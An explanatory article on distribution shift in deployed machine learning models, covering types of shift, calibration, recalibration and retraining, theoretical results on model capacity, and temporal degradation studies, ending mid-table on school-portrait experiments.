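# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning models and the cost of retraining

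## Distribution shift, retraining and how they are measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. Such a model is a formula whose numbers a computer sets from past cases with known outcomes, and those cases come from a particular place and period. Patients, customers, prices and working habits keep changing after training ends, so a model that was accurate in its first month can be very inaccurate three years later, even though nobody has altered it. The usual remedy is retraining, which means refitting the model on newer data, either from scratch or from its current state.

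### A hospital admission model from training to update

Emergency departments can plan beds better if they know early how many patients they will need to admit. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. The model uses what the triage nurse records on arrival (age, postcode, time of day, urgency on a five-point scale, the complaint, earlier visits and free-text notes) to estimate the probability that the hospital will admit the child. The study's records covered 409,307 visits between July 2018 and June 2024, about one in five of which ended in admission.

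In training, the computer adjusts the model's numbers until its probabilities fit the outcomes of past visits, here those of the first year. Developers then normally test the model on visits they kept out of training. Accuracy on these visits, which come from the same period and source as the training cases, is called in-distribution accuracy. A good score shows that the model has picked up regularities and not merely memorised its cases, but it does not show that the model will be accurate for next year's patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes this internal validation from temporal validation, a test on patients from a later period.

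Once in use, the model would run on every arrival, and bed managers would add up the probabilities. For example, three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 would add up to 1.2 expected beds. The Perth model is not yet in use. Williams and colleagues tested it by replaying old records in date order, as if it had been live. Unlike a replay, a live model can change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risk early and the treatment works, some of the predicted events never happen and the predictions look wrong.

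Without retraining, the Perth model's AUROC, a ranking score that runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The average daily gap between predicted and actual admissions grew from 2.73 beds to 10.6, in a hospital that admits about 38 children a day, and the model increasingly predicted too few admissions. A version that the team refitted every week finished 2024 with an AUROC of 0.838 and a gap of 1.78 beds.

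Staff have to notice that a model's performance has declined before they can correct it. This is easy for models that predict admissions, because the true outcome is known within hours or days. Outcomes such as death or a second cancer can take much longer to observe, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists this delay among the main obstacles to monitoring. In the meantime, staff can watch for changes in the inputs, which are a weaker sign of declining performance.

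### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write X for the inputs (everything the nurse records) and Y for the outcome (admitted or not). The frequency of each combination of inputs and outcome is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome. Any change in P(X, Y) is a distribution shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) classifies the types of shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

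Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. Perth admitted 23.5% of infants under one year and 18.2% of children aged five to nine. If a baby boom brings in more infants, total admissions rise, but each infant's chance of admission stays the same, so a model that estimated that chance correctly is still correct. The model does worse when the shift brings more patients of kinds that were rare in the training records, because its estimates for them were poor from the beginning.

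Under **label shift**, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(Y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. The detector flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January, because pneumonia has become more common, though it still looks the same on an X-ray.

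**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, gives an example from radiology. After 2020, doctors might label certain patchy patterns in a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia where they would earlier have written bacterial pneumonia, so the correct label for the same image changes.

Label shift also changes P(Y | X), as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. The same cough is more likely to mean pneumonia in an epidemic than in summer. Unlike concept drift, this change has a known form. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies every patient's odds of having the disease by the same factor, which is the new odds of the disease in the population divided by the old. Anyone who knows the new disease rate can therefore correct every prediction.

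The new rate can also be estimated without new diagnoses. Suppose the detector flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 0.04% of those who do not. At a true rate of 0.1%, that gives the August figure of one flag per thousand patients. If flags rise to 5% of patients, the true rate r must satisfy 0.6r + 0.0004(1 − r) = 0.05, so r is about 8.3%. Lipton and colleagues turned this calculation into a general method. It works with any model, even a biased one, if the model's outputs distinguish between the outcomes, every outcome occurred in the training data, and the label shift assumption holds. That last condition is hard to verify.

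Developers can correct for all three types of shift using recent cases with known outcomes (labelled data), provided there are enough of them and conditions do not change again while they accumulate. Covariate shift and label shift can also be corrected without new outcomes. For covariate shift, developers can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new inputs, and for label shift they can use the calculation above. Concept drift requires new outcomes because the inputs may look exactly as before while the correct answers have changed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) ranks concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to because it changes P(Y | X), the quantity that a predictive model estimates.

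Real shifts combine several kinds of change. At Perth, a classifier distinguished visits of 2022–2024 from those of the first year with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the inputs had changed a great deal. The link between triage urgency and admission had also changed, and the admission rate had risen from 19.7% to 20.9%. The terms for these shifts are used inconsistently. Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" for any loss of performance over time, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other. Each term is most useful in its narrow sense, because the kind of shift determines which repair can work.

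### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases. The AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen admitted child has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who went home. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all children with a predicted probability of 30%, about 30% should be admitted.

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives 1,000 children a 30% probability of admission and another 1,000 a 10% probability, and the hospital admits 150 of the first group and 44 of the second. The ranking is right, because children in the first group are more likely to need a bed. But the probabilities are about twice as high as they should be, and a bed manager who adds them up will prepare 400 beds for 194 children. This error does not affect the AUROC,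 which depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every probability were halved.

This happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. By the end of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients were dying. Van Calster and colleagues report that its AUROC showed no systematic decline over those years. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, by the Perth researchers Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result at a hospital that treats adults and children. A model fitted to data from 2016 and 2017 averaged an AUROC of 0.875 over the next six years, slightly better than in its training period. Its expected calibration error, the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency,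 roughly quadrupled from 0.012 to 0.047, which monitoring the AUROC alone would have missed.

Two numbers describe how a set of probabilities is off. Statisticians convert each probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fit a line to recent cases:

log-odds of admission = a + b × (log-odds of the model's probability)

When b is fixed at 1, the calibration intercept, a, has an ideal value of 0. A negative value means the probabilities are too high on average, and a positive value means they are too low. In the invented case above, the intercept is −0.89.

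The calibration slope, b, describes the spread of the predictions and is ideally 1. Predictions are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1. With a slope of 0.63 and no other fault, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 80%, and a predicted 10% to about 20%. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report this slope for a model of coronary artery disease that doctors in Innsbruck tried on 4,888 patients. The intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too high as well as too extreme.

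### Possible responses, from least to most effort

The easiest response is to change the threshold, the probability at which staff act. If a ward wants an alert for every child with at least a 15% chance of admission, and the model predicts 30% for children whose actual chance is 15%, the ward can set the alert at 30%. The probabilities remain wrong, and so does the bed total. A threshold set without regard to calibration can also do harm. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart disease risk with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimates risk, selects 206.

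Recalibration adjusts the output probabilities without refitting the rest of the model. The simplest form shifts the intercept. In the invented case, subtracting 0.89 from every log-odds lowers a probability of 30% to 15% and one of 10% to 4.4%. Logistic recalibration also corrects the slope. Because these methods estimate only one or two numbers, they need only a fairly small set of recent outcomes. Recalibration does not change the order of the patients, so it cannot correct a model that has begun to rank them wrongly.

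The developers must retrain the model for that, which means re-estimating the effect of every input and requires more data. They must also choose which data to use. At the second Western Australian hospital, the researchers refitted the model on all records since 2016 each time, but the daily bed error still rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues note that a large recent change may carry little weight in such a long history.

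Redesign goes further and changes the inputs, the definition of the outcome or the kind of model. For Perth, Williams and colleagues suggest adding school holidays and epidemiological indicators. Operators can also restrict or withdraw a system instead of repairing it, an option that *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* ties to the level of risk.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* tested how much each updating step improved a model that separates normal early pregnancies from ectopic and failing ones, trying the steps in turn on data from patients in a later period. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better.

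| Update | What changes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.172 |
| Intercept recalibration | The average | 0.165 |
| Logistic recalibration | The average and the spread | 0.158 |
| Refitting | The effect of each input | 0.157 |
| Refitting with new curve shapes | The form of each effect as well | 0.153 |
| Extension | A new input, the hormone progesterone | 0.150 |

Recalibration alone produced almost two thirds of the total gain, and refitting the same inputs added very little to it. Even so, the researchers' statistical procedure for choosing between updates selected refitting over recalibration. The original model was overfitted, meaning it had absorbed chance patterns in its training data, and a slope correction suits that kind of fault. A model affected by concept drift in one important input would probably gain less from recalibration and more from refitting.

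### Capacity and interpretability

A model's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. A logistic regression with five inputs can only add up five weighted effects. A large neural network can fit curves, exceptions and combinations of inputs that nobody specified. When trained on too little data, it will also fit noise, and its predictions then tend to be too extreme.

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can read, such as a short scoring rule ("two points for arrival by ambulance, one for age under one year") or an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. Interpretable models need not have low capacity, though people often treat the two as the same. An additive model can have very flexible curves and stay readable, because a person can print each curve and look at it. A logistic regression on several hundred numbers that a language model has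 extracted from a nurse's note has a simple formula, but no one can tell what its terms mean. The last stage of the Perth system is also a logistic regression, but it combines the outputs of boosted decision trees and neural networks, so a person can't read the full calculation. The researchers ranked the system's inputs by importance (triage urgency came first), which is some help to a doctor but doesn't show how the system calculates its result.

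### Four questions for the evidence

Whether to use a flexible or a simple model, or an opaque or a readable one, depends on four factual questions.

1. Do flexible models lose more accuracy than simple ones when the data shift? The Perth replay cannot settle this, since it compared one ensemble with retrained versions of itself. An answer needs models of different capacity under the same shift.
2. Are the errors of flexible models more confident? A wrong prediction at 95% misleads people more than a wrong one at 55%, and two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how often they produce it.
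3. What does retraining cost? A full refit of the Perth model takes about five minutes on four data-centre processors. Computing is only part of the bill, however. Someone must collect the new outcomes and check the new model, and the update may get cases wrong that the old version got right.
4. Do people correct readable models faster? It seems plausible that a doctor who can see an outdated rule will spot it and fix it sooner. Whether doctors, or anyone else, actually do so is a question for experiments with people.

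## What theory says about flexible and simple models when data change

### Splitting the rise in error

When a model's error rises, it may be receiving harder cases, or the same cases may now have different outcomes. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a short identity to separate these causes. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average loss in the old period on cases with inputs x, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let Z₁(x) be the same average in the new period, and let E₀ and E₁ stand for averaging over the old and the new mix of inputs. Then:

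new error − old error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in round brackets is the effect of covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs changes there. The last part is the effect of a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. Label shift usually contributes to both parts, since it changes both P(X) and P(Y | X).

Suppose a model gets 10% of routine cases and 30% of complicated cases wrong, and 80% of cases are routine. Its error is 14%. Later only 60% of cases are routine, and this covariate shift alone would raise the error to 18%. The relation between inputs and outcomes also changes, so that the model gets 15% of routine cases wrong, and the error reaches 21%. Calculated in this order, covariate shift accounts for four of the seven extra points and the changed relation for three. If the changed relation is calculated first, it accounts for four points and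 covariate shift for three.

A small difference in average accuracy can also hide a much larger decline for some group of patients. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Their method looks for groups whose loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, and then for the inputs responsible.

Some new inputs never occurred in the old data, so their Z₀ is unknown. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new relations only on inputs that are common in both settings, which divides the loss into three parts. Their example model, which predicts whether people have a job, was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

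| Possible source of the extra error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model already predicted badly | Give such people more weight in the West Virginia data and refit |
| People with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states | Collect outcomes in Maryland, or find inputs whose relation to employment is the same in both |
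| Maryland has people of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia | Survey those groups and retrain with them |

Cai and colleagues find the inputs common to both settings by training a second classifier to tell the settings apart and keeping mainly the cases for which it gives both settings similar probabilities. At the children's hospital in Perth, a classifier of this kind could nearly always distinguish recent visits from those of the first year, so any comparison of the old and new relations between inputs and outcomes there would use only a small share of the visits.

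Both decompositions apply to models of any capacity. They can locate a drop in performance after it has happened, but they give no reason to expect a larger drop from a flexible model than from a simple one.

### An upper limit on the new error

Capacity appears explicitly in a result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It sets an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting, the target T, given its error in the setting that supplied the training data, the source S. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the chosen method could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies:

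ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

- **ε_T(h)** and **ε_S(h)** are the classifier's error rates in the target and the source.
- **d̂(U_S, U_T)** measures how far the inputs have moved, using a sample from each setting. Take any two classifiers in H and count how often they disagree in each sample. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the two rates that any pair produces. No outcomes are necessary.
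- **The square root** allows for chance in those samples, which contain m′ cases each. The letter d stands for the VC dimension of H, a measure of capacity. It is the largest number of cases that classifiers in H can divide into two classes in every possible way.
- **λ** is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H achieves.

If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so the true divergence is zero. The harm then appears only in λ, which nobody can calculate without outcomes from the new setting.

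Greater capacity can lower some terms of the limit and raise others. A larger H contains classifiers with a lower source error, and may contain a better compromise between the two settings, which lowers λ. But it also contains more pairs that might disagree, so the divergence can grow, and the allowance for chance grows with d. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a version with another capacity term, proportional to the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of training cases. This term accounts for the risk that a flexible model fitted to few cases is far from the best one in its class.

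The limit is loose. A linear classifier with five inputs has a VC dimension of 6. With 10,000 cases from each setting and δ = 0.05, the allowance for chance alone is 0.44. Raising the VC dimension to 1,000 increases that allowance to 5.6. No error rate can exceed 1, so the inequality then holds even for a classifier that is always wrong.

Even a tighter limit would not predict a model's actual error, because it has to cover the worst pair of classifiers in H, whether or not the trained model resembles either of them. A model with a limit of 0.5 could have an actual error of 0.1, lower than the 0.25 of a model with a limit of 0.3. At Perth the inputs had changed a lot by 2024, yet the AUROC of the unretrained model had fallen by only about 0.05, so much of the change must have mattered little for predicting admission. The inequality identifies quantities that could raise the error, but it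 is not evidence that flexible models lose accuracy faster.

### A cue that stops working

The most familiar way for a model to make confident errors requires only two cues. Suppose a developer can predict a yes-or-no outcome from either cue. The stable cue is right 80% of the time, both during training and later. The temporary cue is right 95% of the time during training but 60% of the time later.

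| Model built on | Accuracy in training period | Accuracy later | Stated confidence later | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cue | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Temporary cue | 95% | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

The model built on the temporary cue starts 15 points ahead and ends 20 points behind. Its confidence stays at 95% because the cue was right that often in training and the inputs look the same as before.

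If the outcomes are equally common and the cues err independently, a correctly fitted model that uses both cues still follows the temporary one whenever they disagree, so its accuracy still falls from 95% to 60%. Its confidence is 98.7% when the cues agree and 82.6% when they disagree. In the later period they disagree in 44% of cases, up from 23%, and the model is right in only 27% of those cases. Someone monitoring the two cues could notice the extra disagreement before any outcomes arrived.

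Relying on the temporary cue can still be sensible if the model is retrained soon enough. If the cue's accuracy falls by five points a year, the model that uses it is more accurate than the stable-cue model for three years and less accurate after that, and over the first six years their average accuracy is the same. A team that refits every year would do better with the temporary cue for most of that time, while a team that expects not to retrain for a decade should prefer the stable one.

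This arithmetic also applies to simple models, because "follow the temporary cue" is a one-line rule. Flexible models are more at risk when the temporary cue is an intricate pattern that a simple model could not fit, but sometimes the intricate pattern is the stable one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Ink is easy to detect, but learning the appearance of the lesion, which would still be informative on unmarked skin, takes far more capacity.

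### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In both the ink and temporary-cue examples, the wrong choice gives the highest in-distribution accuracy, so any developer who maximises that accuracy will make it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. If both cues had been right 95% of the time in training, models built on either one would have scored the same on the held-out test. After the shift, one model would still be right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and the developer would have chosen between them by chance.

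Even a model with two adjustable numbers can have this fault. D'Amour and colleagues use the standard equations for an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. The two versions are almost indistinguishable in the first weeks, but at the peak the first has 30% of the population infected at the same time and the second has about 4.5%.

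Linear models of genetic risk are vulnerable too. Neighbouring genetic variants are so closely correlated that a developer can swap one for another with hardly any effect on accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from data on mostly British people, each with a different selection of variants. Their accuracy was similar on British test data but varied far more among people classed as non-British. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.135, so picking the model that did best on the British test would have been little better for non-British people than picking one at random.

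A model with more adjustable numbers than training cases can usually fit the data in many ways. In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training images. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was not a useful predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

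Predicted probabilities can diverge in the same way. Two networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for the random seed in their last stage of training, had almost the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth type that was not in that data. A comparison between a flexible and a simple method therefore needs several training runs of each, because a difference between single runs may come from the seed.

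### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier usually calculates a score and converts it into a probability. For two outcomes, the usual conversion is the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives 95%, and 10 gives 99.995%, or about one expected error in 22,000 cases.

Suppose a linear classifier adds 0.1 to the score for each unit of some input above the decision boundary, and no training case was more than 30 units above it. The highest predicted probability that can be checked against the training data is then 95%. A case at 100 units gets a score of 10 and a predicted probability near 100%, even though the training data contained no cases like it, because the score keeps rising at the same rate outside the training range.

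Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks also becomes highly confident far from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the inputs. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so a path leading away from the origin in almost any direction eventually stays in one region, where each class's score changes linearly with distance. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes in that region, one class's lead over the others grows without limit and its probability approaches 100%.

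Rescaling the probabilities doesn't stop confidence from rising as cases get farther out. Dividing every score by 2 turns a 10 into a 5 and lowers the confidence from 99.995% to 99.3%, but a case twice as far out gets 99.995%. The recalibration methods that hospitals use have the same limitation because they also apply a fixed adjustment to the score.

What matters is the shape of the function beyond the data:

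| Model | Score far from the data | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Continues in a straight line | Approaches 100% |
| ReLU network | Continues in a straight line within an outer region | Approaches 100% |
| Decision tree | Stays constant | Stays at the value of the outermost branch |
| Radial basis function network | Fades to zero | Approaches equal probabilities for all classes |

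A decision tree sorts cases by a series of thresholds ("older than 12?") and gives every case beyond the last threshold the same probability. If 95% of the training cases there had the outcome, the tree predicts 95% no matter how far beyond the threshold a new case lies. That prediction may be badly wrong, but it does not become more extreme with distance. Sums of many trees can have very high capacity, but they are also constant beyond their last thresholds. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs near a particular training case. The network therefore has no basis for preferring any class when an input is far from all the training cases, and its probabilities reflect that. Choosing a simple model does not prevent predictions from becoming more extreme with distance, since the simplest model in the table has this flaw and some very flexible ones do not.

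The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. But Hein and colleagues found that networks can be very confident about meaningless images too. They reduced the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. Hospital records also rarely drift extremely far from the training data, so many outdated models are probably overconfident because their inputs look familiar but have changed in meaning, as in the two-cue example.

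### The case for simple models

The best-known argument that simple models last longer comes from the statistician David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), which begins with diminishing returns. If several inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with one another, the first explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4, because each new input mostly repeats information from the earlier ones. The exact weights given to the inputs often matter little as well. If ten standardised inputs all have correlations of 0.8 with one another, any weighted sum with non-negative weights has a correlation of at least 0.82 with their plain sum.

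Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with a straight boundary, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen data sets. Linear discriminant analysis achieved at least 85% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common class, and usually more than 90%. Complex methods gained the rest by fitting fine detail in the data. Hand's central claim is that coarse features of a population are more likely to persist than fine ones, so this gain is the part of a model's performance most likely to disappear when the data change.

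His main evidence is a set of personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a decision tree and a linear discriminant to early customers and applied both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to shrink at around the 40,000th customer. Since the loans ran for two years, the bank would not have had full outcomes for the first 5,000 customers until about that point, so it could not have used the tree when its lead was greatest.

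That result comes from one tree on one bank's data, and Hand reports a shrinking lead, not a reversal. Stine wrote in *Comment* that he had expected someone of Hand's experience to offer many more examples of complex models failing. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, supplied further evidence for simple rules but described an exception to the argument. He noted that methods exist for comparing classifiers when future class frequencies and misclassification costs are unknown, so uncertainty about those two quantities need not make small differences meaningless.

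The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, in Behavioral Scientist, sets out the principle and uses Google Flu Trends as a cautionary example. A conference report by Informa Connect gives his explanation in terms of bias, which is a method's systematic error, and variance, which is how much its answers would change if it had learned from a different sample. Dividing money equally among N investments ignores all data, so it has bias but no variance. In six of seven tests in Gigerenzer's research, this rule made more money than the Markowitz method, which calculates an optimal portfolio from estimated returns and risks.

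The variance explanation is sound for small samples, but a shortage of data is a different problem from a changing world. Variance makes a flexible model unreliable even if nothing changes, and collecting more data reduces it. But nobody can learn what changed in 2024 from more 2019 data. Gigerenzer recommends complex models when data are plentiful and uncertainty is low, and simple models when data are scarce and uncertainty is high. His advice does not cover plentiful data in an unstable world, which is often the situation of a large hospital or an online shop.

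### Where the argument for simplicity runs out

Simple models can be inaccurate even before the data change. On one of Hand's ten data sets, linear discriminant analysis achieved 91% of the possible improvement but still misclassified 8.3% of cases, nearly six times the 1.4% of the best method. Hand acknowledges this but responds that small differences in error rates may vanish once conditions change. The differences may also persist. For example, a simple model whose accuracy fell from 75% to 72% would be more stable than a flexible one that fell from 90% to 80%, but still less accurate.

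Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected that new methods can be important progress even when their inventors oversell them. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and accepted one of Friedman's examples, the automatic reading of zip codes, adding that the distributions in that task are probably fairly static. The remaining disagreement is over how much of a flexible model's advantage depends on things that will change, which will differ between handwriting and consumer credit.

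Covariate shift can even favour the flexible model. Suppose the chance of admission falls with age among young children and rises again among teenagers. A straight line fitted mostly to young children slopes downwards and underestimates the risk for teenagers. If more teenagers start to arrive, the line's average error rises although no patient's risk has changed. A flexible model trained on enough teenagers to learn the curve stays accurate. Hand himself makes the general point that a change in the mix of inputs does no harm if the inputs include everything relevant and the model can represent the true relation, but he adds that it would take a brave person to claim that both conditions hold.

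The last reply concerns pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large, varied collection of data before fitting it to their task. The collection may cover kinds of input that are missing from the task's own data. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger relative of ResNet-50 pretrained on roughly 300 million images. Its accuracy was 55.5% on pixelated images, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, and 52.0% against 25.9% on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. BiT was also better on ordinary images, but only by about ten points. Its greater size may explain part of the advantage. Underspecification also remained, since BiT's accuracy on low-contrast images varied more between training runs than ResNet-50's did.

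This kind of pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs, but much less with concept drift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. A pixelated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a borrower with the same salary and debts may have a different risk of default after interest rates rise.

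## Controlled experiments on how fast different models degrade

Theory does not settle whether flexible models lose more accuracy than simple ones, so researchers have tested this on historical records. They train several kinds of model on the same records up to some date, leave them unchanged, and score them on later records. Because every model has the same training data and the same test cases, the comparison is much fairer than one between systems at different companies or hospitals.

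### Reading a matrix of training dates and test dates

Repeating the experiment with several cutoff dates produces a matrix. Each row is a training cutoff and each column a test period. The accuracies in this example are invented:

| Trained on data up to | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| 2022 | 89% | 88% | 80% |
| 2023 | 89% | 88% | 84% |

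The diagonal (90, 88, 84) holds the in-distribution scores, on held-out cases from the last period of training. Cells to the right of the diagonal are scores on later data, and cells to the left show whether a model still works on earlier periods. The 2021 model (top row) loses 14 points in two years. But when all three models are tested on the same 2023 cases (right-hand column), it is only 8 points behind the newest one. It loses the other 6 points because the 2023 cases are harder, even for an up-to-date model.

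*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) summarizes such a matrix with three numbers: the average of the diagonal, the average of all cells to its right, and the difference between these averages, which it calls decay. The values here are 87.3%, 80.0% and 7.3 points.

In a full matrix with K periods, the average gap between cutoff and test is (K + 1)/3 periods. Holzinger and Colletti's portrait data have 104 yearly periods, so their "future" score describes models that are on average about 35 years out of date, and hardly anyone would run a model for that long without updating it.

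### Four model types on 32 datasets

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four common methods: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), random forests (averages of many decision trees), gradient boosting (decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and neural networks. The 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

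Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairings of a method with a dataset. In each simulation, they chose a random launch date and a random model age, trained the model on data from the year before launch, and divided its mean squared error at that age by its error at launch. A ratio of 2 means the error has doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairings.

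The 91% is the share of pairings that got worse, not the amount of accuracy lost, and the study gives no minimum rise in error for a pairing to count. The effect of a given relative rise in error also depends on how accurate the model was at the start. If squared error doubles, a model that explained 90% of the variation in an outcome still explains 80%, while one that explained 70% explains only 40%. The study accepted models across this whole range. It also left out datasets with abrupt changes or missing records, so its sample does not represent models in general. Every deployment was simulated, so the 91% does not measure how many systems in actual use have got worse or whether anyone was harmed.

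On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose steeply, while a ridge regression model with the same training and test data remained accurate. Resolving the dispute over simple models requires comparisons like this, but this is a single chosen example. The published results do not include a degradation rate for each method, so they do not show whether neural networks usually fail sooner.

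Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, because some models held up while the data drifted and others failed while the data looked stable. The observation is useful, but the conclusion goes too far. A fixed model has the same expected error as long as the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same. A persistent rise in error therefore means that this distribution has changed, even if a graph of the outcome shows nothing unusual. A better reading is that the same change can ruin one model and barely affect another.

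Some of the apparent ageing was seasonal. Errors in predicting flight delays and waiting times rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, although the original data had no apparent yearly cycle. When the researchers trained a network on three months of Basel weather instead of a full year, its error became more periodic and reached higher peaks. A model fitted to one season can look outdated six months later and recover six months after that. In other cases the typical error barely changed while the gap between good and bad deployments widened, which monitoring only the average error would not reveal.

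### A century of school portraits

Holzinger and Colletti used fewer datasets but many more kinds of neural network. Their longest series consists of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict each student's recorded sex. They trained four families of network, each in three sizes:

- Plain networks (multilayer perceptrons) treat the image as a list of pixels, with no notion of which pixels are neighbours.
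- Convolutional networks search for the same small local patterns all over the image.
- Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, which make deep ones easier to train.
- Vision transformers divide the image into patches and learn which patches to combine.

Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine frozen pretrained encoders, fitting only a new linear layer at the end of each. The encoders were large networks that other developers had already trained on big image collections.

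The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over all cutoffs. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained on later portraits. The calculation uses 50% as the accuracy of guessing, since the sexes are about equally common.

| Model | Numbers fitted to the portraits | Points lost | Accuracy on later years | Advantage over guessing kept |
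|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 2.1 million | 13.7 | 79.0% | 68% |
| Small convolutional network | 94,000 | 12.3 | 74.7% | 67% |
| Large plain network | 2.1 million | 12.2 | 72.7% | 65% |
| Small plain network | 98,000 | 7.1 | 62.3% | 63% |
| Large vision transformer | 2.2 million | 8.0 | 60.3% | 56% |
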